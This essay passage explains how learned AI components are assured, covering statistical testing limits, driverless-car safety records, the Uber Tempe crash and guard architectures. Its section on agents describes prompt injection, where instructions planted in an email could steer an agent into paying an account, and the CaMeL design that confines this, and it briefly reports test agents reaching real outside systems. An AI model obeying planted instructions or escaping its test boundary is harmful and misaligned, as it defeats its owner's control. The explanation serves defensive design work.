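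The method is harder to use outside mathematics, because proofs there rely on premises about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a general-purpose model could present its answer as the conclusion of something like a proof, which a program would then check. The program could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it would also have to find out whether the premises are true, perhaps by looking them up in Wikipedia. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only limited assurance from this.

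### Agents that read outside text

Language model agents are models that can operate other software, for example to read email, search files or make payments. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that when people delegate authority to a system they don't fully understand, the problem becomes what to allow it to do. One reason is that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs may be able to steer it. An outsider may be able to manipulate an agent just by placing instructions in a document it will read, whereas manipulating an employee requires deceiving a person, and organisations train their staff to resist this.

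An agent receives its owner's request and the contents of a document as the same kind of text, so it may follow instructions in the document. Developers can train it to ignore them, but they can't show that it always will. Several designs therefore treat the model as untrusted once it reads anything from outside.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this by dividing the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software. Suppose the supermarket's manager asks an assistant to send the night manager the delivery times from a supplier's latest email. The steps would go as follows:

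1. One model reads the manager's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the delivery times, looks up the night manager's address in the staff directory and sends the message.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the delivery times. It has no access to any tools, so all it can do is return a value.
3. The ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
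4. Before each action, the software checks the values against the owner's rules. One rule might be that information from suppliers may go only to staff.

If the email contains an instruction to pay a new account, the second model might try to follow it but has no means of paying. The program has no payment step, and the model that wrote it never received the email. The email also cannot change where the message is sent, because the address comes from the staff directory. Part of this arrangement is what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing that data.

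The design doesn't protect the delivery times. A hostile supplier can write false ones, and the second model can misread true ones. The manager still depends on the first model to turn the request into the right program. If that model misidentifies the night manager, the message passes every rule and goes to the wrong member of staff.

The assistant also has to plan before it reads the email. If the manager says "deal with whatever the supplier wants", the right steps depend on the email, and no program written beforehand can include them all. The owner then has to either let the email influence the plan, which brings back the original danger, or ask a person to read the email first.

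A simpler design removes one of the agent's abilities. An assistant that reads outside email and customer records but cannot send anything out of the shop has no direct way to leak the records. It can still give the manager a misleading summary, and it can't be used to answer customers.

### Tasks without a cheap check

Much of the work people want from learned components has no certificate. Bloomfield and Rushby mention strategy, for games or for real situations, as a field with no reliable method of analysis. The only automatic checks they can suggest for a proposed strategy are the critic that helped train the system and another AI system. Even where good tools exist, a component may propose something too original for them to assess. For example, a simulator designed for ordinary aircraft may not handle one whose left and right sides differ. Explanations also don't help people who lack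 the knowledge to judge them, such as a patient given advice by an "AI doctor".

Designers can sometimes make part of such a task checkable. A model that summarises a long report could support each point with a quotation, and a simple program could confirm that every quotation appears in the report. Bloomfield and Rushby think a model has less opportunity to invent things when it works from supplied documents, although a search program may supply the wrong ones. But someone would still have to read the report to confirm that the summary includes everything important, and the summary was meant to make that reading unnecessary.

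### The cost of restrictions

Restrictions also make a component less useful, which creates pressure to relax them. Suppose the office assistant can handle 60% of requests with permission only to read files, and each of eight further permissions would let it handle another 5%. Each permission looks worth granting when the owner considers it on its own. After all eight are granted, the assistant can handle every request and do almost any kind of damage. The designers of security kernels had the same experience with their printer programs, where exemptions let the system do its job but increased the amount of software that had to be correct.

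A common compromise is to let the component propose an action and have a person approve it. This works only if the person considers each proposal. Bloomfield and Rushby report that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. Their most serious example is military intelligence software that can identify 100 potential targets a day, compared with about 50 a year for human analysts. Military doctrine requires people to select and approve the actual targets, but it is difficult for them to do so meaningfully with so many to review. The decision may therefore depend almost entirely on the software, even though its official role is only to make suggestions.

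Requiring approval is more realistic when requests are rare. If the assistant handles routine orders within its £500 limit and asks the owner about larger ones, the owner might get two requests a week and have time to read both.

### When the boundary fails

Every boundary is part of the trusted computing base. If the boundary between the camera and the till has a gap, the till depends on the camera, and the designers may not know it. Anderson has seen many systems that vendors advertised as secure, or even had certified, because the hardware was secure. These systems broke badly when a particular application ran on them or when people used them in ways the designers hadn't expected.

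Supporters of this remedy can reply that engineers can verify boundaries, like simple guards, in the usual way. But the more capable the component is, the more the boundary has to withstand. A boundary that contains accidental faults may not contain a component that can try many actions and learn which get through. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems.

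It can also be hard to know which connections matter until somebody cuts them. After the WannaCry malware infected machines in several British hospitals in May 2017, the hospitals shut down their networks to stop it spreading. Anderson notes that they had standby generators but no standby network. They then had to close their emergency departments, because X-ray images reached the operating theatres through a server in a distant town.

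Information can also get past a boundary indirectly. A lender might remove race from an applicant's data so that it cannot affect the decision, but a learned component may use a substitute, such as postcode. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that keeping race in the training data but assigning it at random may be better, because the component then learns nothing useful from it. Even then, the component might learn the racial pattern from postcodes.

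A learned component's effects are hardest to limit when they come through people relying on what it writes. OpenAI's speech-to-text program Whisper cannot prescribe drugs, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that it can add phrases nobody said, which in medical records can produce a wrong list of a patient's prescriptions. If a doctor relies on that list, the patient's safety depends on the transcript, whatever permissions the program has. The hospital then has to find out how often the transcripts are wrong.

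## How much testing and operating experience can show

The simplest way for the hospital to measure how often its transcripts are wrong is to compare some of them with the recordings. Suppose staff check 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no dangerous error. They can then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one transcript in 1,000 contains one, because at any higher rate, a sample of that size would be free of dangerous errors less than 5% of the time. They don't need to know how the transcription program works. Engineers disagree about which levels of risk this method works for. If it worked for all of them, it would hardly matter that a learned component lacks a design.

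### Failure-free hours

Two papers from 1993 worked out the limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t0 hours without failing, about which the observer knows nothing else. Assume that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate, and that every possible rate is equally plausible beforehand. Then

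P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0 ÷ (t0 + t)

After n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is 1/2. The chance of another 10n hours without one is only 1 in 11, or about 9%.

By this formula, a system would need a billion hours of testing to have an even chance of meeting the aircraft limit of a billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Bloomfield and Rushby put that at around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of this kind prompted their paper.

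Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar figure with a different calculation. Their example system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, which means it runs for ten billion hours on average before failing. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

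One exception is a system that receives an input only once a month. If testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same level in 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testers cannot save time this way. The steering component of a car or a hospital cart has the same problem.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers did this. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which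 could be of any severity.

### What prior confidence adds

The even-bet rule applies only to an observer who has no other information. Builders of conventional systems usually have some, because they have examined the design. They usually combine this knowledge with test results through Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on those probabilities when a test produces few or no failures.

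In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose a company aims for a rate a hundred times lower, and is 90% confident before road testing that its car achieves this. It wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

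Of 100 designs in this position, 90 would meet the goal. In the worst case, the other ten would be only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, which would make them hard to detect. After 69 million miles, about 89 of the 90 good designs and about five of the ten bad ones would still have no deaths on their record. A design with no recorded deaths would therefore have about a 95% chance of meeting the goal.

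| Starting point | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics, which uses no prior confidence | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

Strong prior confidence cuts the test to a quarter of its length, while weak confidence makes it longer than the classical test. This argument never supports a claim that the car is safer than the original goal, however far it drives.

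Bloomfield and Rushby give a simpler example. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without failure, another 10n are likely. A worst-case calculation gives a chance of at least 96%, compared with 9% under the even-bet rule. Most of that 96% comes from the engineers' prior confidence rather than the test, because anyone who is 95% sure that a system has no faults is already at least 95% sure that it will never fail because of one. With only 50% prior confidence, the chance of another 10n hours without failure could be as low as 60%. The argument therefore depends on whether the engineers can justify the 95%.

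### Where the confidence comes from

For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby can point to aviation, where checking code is slow and expensive and no accident on record has come from failed verification. Littlewood and Strigini were more sceptical about how much a development method's past successes prove. If all we know about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so reaching 95% would take 18 successes in a row. Each success would have to be a system that had actually achieved ultra-high reliability, and the new system would have to resemble the old ones closely. Aviation's long record answers this objection well for aircraft software, but not for software in general.

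There is much less evidence for a learned component. Its developers cannot examine a written design, and their training methods change too quickly for many earlier components to be both closely similar and long in use. Often the component is also already known to make errors, so nobody can be 95% confident that it has no faults. The fruit camera, for example, gets one item in a thousand wrong.

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to systems that sometimes fail, but failures greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose a fleet has had 43 fatal events and its owner wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than human drivers. Classical statistics requires about 5 billion miles of driving to support that claim, while the conservative method requires about 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal.

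Their favourable 69-million-mile figure also depends little on the learned component. Their example of a source for the 90% prior confidence is a guard, made up of simpler safety channels that back up the machine learning and that engineers can verify in the usual way. A "possibly perfect" guard would be an especially good source. The calculation is useful to someone who has such a guard, but it doesn't show that testing can replace one.

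### Extending the claim year by year

A new type of aircraft doesn't need a billion hours of assurance on its first day, because there are only a few copies of it. Bootstrapping takes advantage of this by using each period of failure-free operation to justify a longer one. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, which is about eleven aircraft running day and night. With the tenfold gain from prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that year. If it passes without failure, the total of 110,000 hours supports about 1.1 million more. At that rate, the fleet could run for more than a billion hours in its fifth year.

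Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this kind of reasoning. The slides for his talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) list bootstrapping by miles, phased deployment and "probably perfect" arguments among schemes that won't work as people hope. He considers it unsafe to test a car on public roads with no driver, and says bootstrapping does not fix that. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping that starts from justified prior confidence, but not bootstrapping based on tests and accumulated miles alone.

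They agree with him that early users face a greater risk. Surviving one year is weaker evidence than surviving two, so the estimated failure rate is highest at the start. They reply that the risk is tolerable from the beginning and then falls, which fits the British principle of keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable.

The reply works for an aircraft if engineers have thoroughly examined its software. Without any prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would give only a 9% chance of getting through the first 100,000 hours of service. The first passengers would then be doing most of the testing, which is what Koopman objects to. Neither side accepts bootstrapping without justified prior confidence, so they disagree less about learned components than it seems.

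Bootstrapping also assumes that no failures occur. When an airliner has an incident, investigators look for the cause, and the regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. This is a good reason to investigate every failure, but a fleet that is getting safer may still be far less safe than its target requires.

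### What a driverless fleet's record can support

Driverless taxis are the best case for judging a learned system from outside, because they carry passengers in real traffic and their crashes can be counted without understanding the neural networks inside. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman notes that the industry claims fewer severe crashes and says its cars are usually not at fault. He considers a net reduction in harm only the starting point for calling the cars safe enough.

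How much a record can support depends on how common the event is. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles in cities where human drivers have one injury crash every 500,000 miles, and that the fleet has had 60 such crashes. For deaths, take the 2013 national rate. The comparison would look like this:

| Event | Expected from human drivers | Fleet's record | Fleet's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
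|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 200 | 60 | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.39) |
| Fatal events, if the fleet has none | 1.09 | 0 | 0 (0 to 3.4) |
| Fatal events, if the fleet has one | 1.09 | 1 | 0.92 (0.02 to 5.1) |

The injury figures would be strong evidence, because luck could not plausibly explain so large a difference, and nobody would need to examine the system's internal workings to see it. The death figures would show very little, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal events over that distance. A record with no fatal events would also be compatible with a rate three times the human one.

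The same limit applies to real fleets. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo, a driverless car company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Human drivers would have averaged about 0.2 fatal events over that distance, so a record of no fatal events could not have shown that the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

It is reasonable to infer that a fleet with far fewer injury crashes will probably have fewer deaths too, and the injury record is better evidence than the count of deaths. But this inference assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is roughly the same for machines as for human drivers, and machines can fail in unfamiliar ways. A count of ordinary collisions gives little warning of a failure like the one in San Francisco, where a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim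 for several yards.

The comparison group matters as much as the mileage. A national average covers motorway driving, drunk drivers and old cars, while a taxi fleet may keep to slower city streets. Drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, while a fleet's sensors may record every bump. In the example, if careful drivers on the same streets had 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles, the fleet's rate would be 0.6 times theirs instead of 0.3. The interval would be 0.46 to 0.77, which still indicates a lower crash rate for the fleet, but by a much smaller margin.

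Companies also count disengagements, which are times when a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

What operating experience can show also depends on how detailed the records are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. It makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. They show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. It is also difficult to decide what counts as a failure. If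 the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually in a simulation.

### Updates and new conditions

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but retraining makes each version of a learned component a new one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old record is then worth. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. To make the same claim for version B, the company needs more miles:

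| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt that version B is at least as safe as version A requires 19 million miles of driving. With a 20% doubt, B needs more miles than A did. This seems absurd, but it happens because the company had 90% confidence that A met its goal, whereas for B it has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. An even longer record for A may not help, because past a certain point it suggests A was exceptionally safe, which makes it more plausible that B is worse.

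Retraining can alter every number in a network, so it is hard to see how a developer could be 99% confident that nothing important got worse. A guard can help here too. If most of the car's safety comes from a simple, unchanging backup, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. But Zhao and colleagues caution that a new version of the learned part also changes which failures the backup has to handle, as happened when the supermarket retrained its camera and the cashier's coverage fell.

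The same calculation applies when a company moves its cars to another city. The miles driven in the first city take the place of version A's miles, and the company needs confidence that the second city is no more dangerous. For software in general, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on a program, so testers could not convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

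One partial solution is to keep separate figures for different situations, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for learned components. A shop that knew its camera's error rates in daylight and under the evening lights could have calculated the effect of longer opening hours before extending them. But dividing the record leaves less data for each situation, and there is still none for situations that haven't occurred yet. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend that the safety argument for an autonomous system also cover whether the system will stay trustworthy as its environment and the threats to it change.

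### Which levels testing can reach

For a system that runs continuously, the failure-free time needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the required failure rate:

| Required failure rate | Failure-free hours | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | about 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | about 340 years |

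Testing alone can therefore support a claim of one failure in 1,000 hours for almost any learned component, provided that the tests resemble real use and someone can tell when the component has failed. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that even this is demanding. Experience with a large fleet can support a claim of one failure in a million hours if the developers don't change the software for several months and society can accept the failures that occur during the trial. A claim of one in a billion can't be supported without strong prior confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

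Whether operating experience can show that driverless cars are safe enough depends on the target death rate. To show that they match human drivers, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in about seven months. If the cars were ten times safer than human drivers, they would have about a 74% chance of driving that far without a death. But matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although about 3,200 people a year die on its roads now. They think the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. To show that its cars were 100 times better, the same fleet would need to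 drive for about 55 years without a death.

Simulation could shorten the wait if it reproduced rare accidents faithfully. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 109 fatal events. Those miles support a claim about deaths only as far as someone can show that simulated accidents happen as often as real ones, and for the same reasons. Developers could test this by predicting the rate of a less severe event in a new city and comparing it with the rate observed there.

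Better evidence about the learned component would also help by raising the prior. Neural network verification can supply some for small networks. For larger ones, the most useful evidence would be a long series of components trained by the same method, each with a failure rate claim that its developers published before it entered service. If the claims held up over years of use, developers would have some justified confidence in the next component trained that way. They would have to keep their methods stable long enough to build and use such a record.

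## Whether a guard can perceive the world without machine learning

Until developers build up such a record, much of the confidence in a driverless car has to come from its guard. Engineers can verify the guard's braking calculation in the usual way, but the calculation depends on the distance to an obstacle. If a learned component supplies that distance and gets it wrong, the car can hit someone even though the guard's calculation is correct.

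### Perception and action

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous system into a perception part and an action part. The perception part turns sensor data into a local model of what is nearby, where it is and how it is moving. The action part combines this with a domain model, which describes how such things behave, to choose a move. For the hospital cart, the local model might contain a trolley four metres ahead, while the domain model would include the cart's braking distance and the speed at which people walk. The two models together make up the cart's world model.

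Actions are easier to guard than perception. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a guard that simulates each proposed action against the system's model of the world and checks whether it is safe. Perception can rarely be checked in a similar way, because the system usually has no independent knowledge of the world to compare with its model. The cashier can check the fruit camera only because the cashier can also see the fruit.

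If a guard's local model is wrong, its verdict may be too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call a system "assuredly guarded" only if engineers can assure its guards and the guards use no machine learning to perceive or act. The geofenced aircraft qualifies, because its guard can locate it with ordinary navigation instruments. A self-driving car does not qualify if its guard needs a learned component to find pedestrians and read traffic signs.

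Whether a guard can perceive the world without machine learning depends largely on whether it has to measure something or recognise it. A radar measures distance by timing a radio echo, and an engineer can explain from physics when the reading will be right. Deciding that the object is a child about to step off the kerb requires recognition, which conventional programs do badly. Detecting lane markings falls in between. Conventional programs can do it, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that these programs may also be hard to verify.

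They also doubt that engineers can assure learned perception well enough for a guard to rely on it. Proofs of robustness do not yet scale to a car's object detector, and a robust detector can still be inaccurate. Accuracy also depends on sensor fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors, and they cite a fatal crash as an example of fusion going wrong.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US agency that investigates transport accidents reconstructed the car's last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The car's software then interpreted her as follows:

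| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
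| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of objects in its class. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the previous positions. It had no goal for an object classed as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Neither prediction fitted a person walking across the road. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

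The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, when the software predicted that she would move along the next lane, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact. With a half-second delay and Uber's limit on automatic braking, it could have stopped in about 39 metres.

The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the software planned only a gradual slowdown.

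The car also had a human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency but spent most of the last six seconds looking down. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes.

### Eight ways to arrange the parts

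Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures for a system with learned perception and learned action. In their table, an action guard checks proposed moves against a local model built by machine learning, while a backup guard perceives the world separately, without machine learning.

| No. | Arrangement | What has to be trusted for safety | Can engineers assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
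| 1 | No guard | Learned perception and learned action | No |
| 2 | Backup guard | The backup guard | Yes |
| 3 | Action guard using the main system's model | Learned perception and the action guard | No |
| 4 | 2 and 3 combined | The backup guard | Yes |
| 5 | Action guard with its own learned perception and model | The guard and its learned perception | No |
| 6 | Action guard using one model built by two different perception systems | The guard and the combined perception | Weakly |
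| 7 | 2 and 6 combined | The backup guard | Yes |
| 8 | 7 with several backup guards and a detector that selects one | The selected guard and the detector | Yes |

Every "yes" in the table depends on a backup guard without machine learning and covers only the hazards that guard can detect. The other protections make the guard act less often. Architecture 2 suits a geofenced aircraft, but Bloomfield and Rushby say using it in a self-driving car would need careful justification, because only a crude picture of the road is possible without machine learning.

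Architecture 3 is less safe than it looks. Suppose a car plans 1,000 dangerous moves, and in 900 of them its perception has missed or misjudged something. An action guard that uses the same model stops only the other 100, even if its software is perfect. Its coverage is 10%, so the car's dependence on its learned parts falls only from 1 to about 0.9.

For most of the last six seconds before the crash, the Uber car's model of its surroundings contained either a stationary object outside the car's lane or a vehicle or bicycle moving along the next lane. An action guard relying only on that model would have had no reason to intervene until the last second or two. Architecture 4 adds a backup guard that doesn't use that model. The action guard still helps because, when the model is correct, it stops bad plans before the backup has to brake.

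In architecture 5, the guard has its own perception, which can be simpler than the main system's. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it might detect objects without classifying them and surround each one with a cautious "safety box". This guard would not have had to decide whether the woman in Tempe was a vehicle or a bicycle. If it missed a tenth of what the main system missed, 90 of the 900 perception failures would get through, but if it missed half, 450 would. Nobody can be sure in advance how often two perception systems will miss the same thing, so engineers can't claim the lower figure just because they built the systems separately.

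The distinction between architectures 5 and 6 is less clear than the table suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby rate 5 as no better than 3 because nothing compares its two models, but a guard makes a kind of comparison whenever it rejects a move that looked safe in the main system's model. Both architectures depend on the two perception systems rarely failing together. Merging the models avoids false alarms caused by disagreements between them, but the merging step can also fail, as it did in Uber's car.

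Architecture 7 puts a backup guard behind the merged model. The weak assurance from Architecture 6 is then enough, as it is for any middle layer with an assured backup. The car's safety still depends on somebody building that backup.

### Emergency braking as the backup

Automatic emergency braking is the obvious candidate for a guard that perceives the world without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as basically a conventional control system with a simple sensor, such as a radar. They think engineers could strongly assure it for limited conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at speeds below 80 mph.

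The Tempe crash gives this idea some support. Uber's car was a modified Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it doesn't show how often the car would have perceived her well enough to brake. The NTSB notes that Volvo's system detected pedestrians only at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed just before the emergency.

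Uber and Volvo switched off Volvo's automatic braking because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving, which the NTSB considered an extra layer of safety.

According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. A 2024 federal rule sets a higher standard. Under the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle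 is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, called automatic emergency braking "mature enough" to require when it announced the rule. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* adds that the proposal includes procedures to verify that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions and alert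 the driver.

Speed makes perception harder because the guard has to act from further away. With the earlier braking figures for the car, a guard needs 35 metres at 45 mph and about 62 metres at 62 mph, so it must detect a stopped vehicle at almost twice the distance. The trouble in low light suggests that many of these systems rely on cameras. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some also use machine learning to perceive, in which case they are not backup guards of the kind in the table.

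Production systems also brake when nothing is in the way. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, describes drivers' reports of trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend. The US road safety regulator has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

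Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

A radar-based guard without machine learning may still be possible. Manufacturers build these systems to help an attentive driver at a reasonable price, and the federal rule requires more than avoiding highway collisions, which is Bloomfield and Rushby's example. But a backup guard for a driverless car has to be much more dependable than a driver's aid. If the regulator doubts that manufacturers can meet a set of track tests by 2029, a backup guard that rarely misses anything on real roads is probably many years away.

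### Guards for narrow conditions

Architecture 8 divides the backup's job among guards that each handle one situation. This is meant to make the job easier, because each guard can use the sensor and response that suit its situation. For driving in traffic, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, the guard could use cameras and conventional image processing to see further ahead, and respond by reducing the car's speed. They borrow the term micro-ODD for a set of conditions this narrow. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design a whole system.

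A detector has to recognise the current conditions and switch to the right guard, unless all the guards are left on, which Bloomfield and Rushby warn might cause too many false alarms. They expect the detector to need machine learning, but for a task simple enough that careful training and testing might provide adequate assurance. In their longer report, they say a detector could conceivably work without machine learning.

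The detector may need to be more accurate than you might expect. Suppose the right guard misses one danger in 1,000, the wrong guard misses half of them, and the detector chooses the wrong guard 1% of the time. The car then misses about 6 dangers in 1,000, and the detector's mistakes account for 5 of them. The detector would have to be right about 99.8% of the time to cause no more misses than the right guard does. It should probably also choose the most cautious guard when conditions are unclear, such as on the slip road between a motorway and a city street.

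Some conditions are much easier to detect than others. Uber's software could start driving only on routes that Uber had already mapped, and it warned the operator before the car left the mapped area. Uber also ruled out testing in heavy rain and snow, but relied on the operator to follow that rule. A map can help the detector tell a motorway from a side street, but it won't show that the road is icy or that a street market has closed one lane.

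### Perception that predicts its input

Another approach is to design the learned perception so that its errors can be detected as they happen. Conventional perception works from effects back to causes. A camera produces an image, and a network is used to infer which objects caused it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is inherently difficult, and object that it prioritizes momentary sensor data over everything the system has already learned about its surroundings.

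They recommend predictive processing, which many researchers believe is how human perception works. The system uses its world model to predict what its sensors will report next, compares the prediction with the actual readings, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Suppose the hospital cart is 10 metres from a parked trolley and approaching it at one metre per second. The model predicts that the distance will be 9.5 metres in half a second. A reading of 9.4 metres leads to a small correction. If the trolley has vanished, the error is too large to correct in this way, and the system treats it as a "surprise".

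A slower process then looks for an explanation, using a more detailed model of how the world works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that has been tracking a vehicle ahead when the vehicle suddenly disappears. One explanation might be that an undetected truck is hiding it, perhaps a white truck against pale clouds. The slower process would add the truck to the model, so that the system checks for it with its sensors, and the car could change lanes as a precaution. They based the example on a 2020 crash in Taiwan involving a Tesla.

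A system like this might have helped in Tempe. Uber's software predicted several times that the woman would stay still, but she kept walking. A predictive system could have treated each error as evidence that its model was wrong. Even a short conventional program could have counted how often the classification changed and slowed the car after the third change.

But surprise reveals only a disagreement between the model and the sensors. If the car has never detected the white truck and the network classifies its side as cloud, the model also predicts cloud and there is no surprise. The same is true of a concrete block that the car consistently classifies as a cardboard box. The method could also make some mistakes harder to notice, since a system that predicts an empty road might treat a faint sign of an obstacle as noise.

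Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in this design and would still add an emergency backup. In the shorter paper, they treat assured perception as a longer-term goal.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

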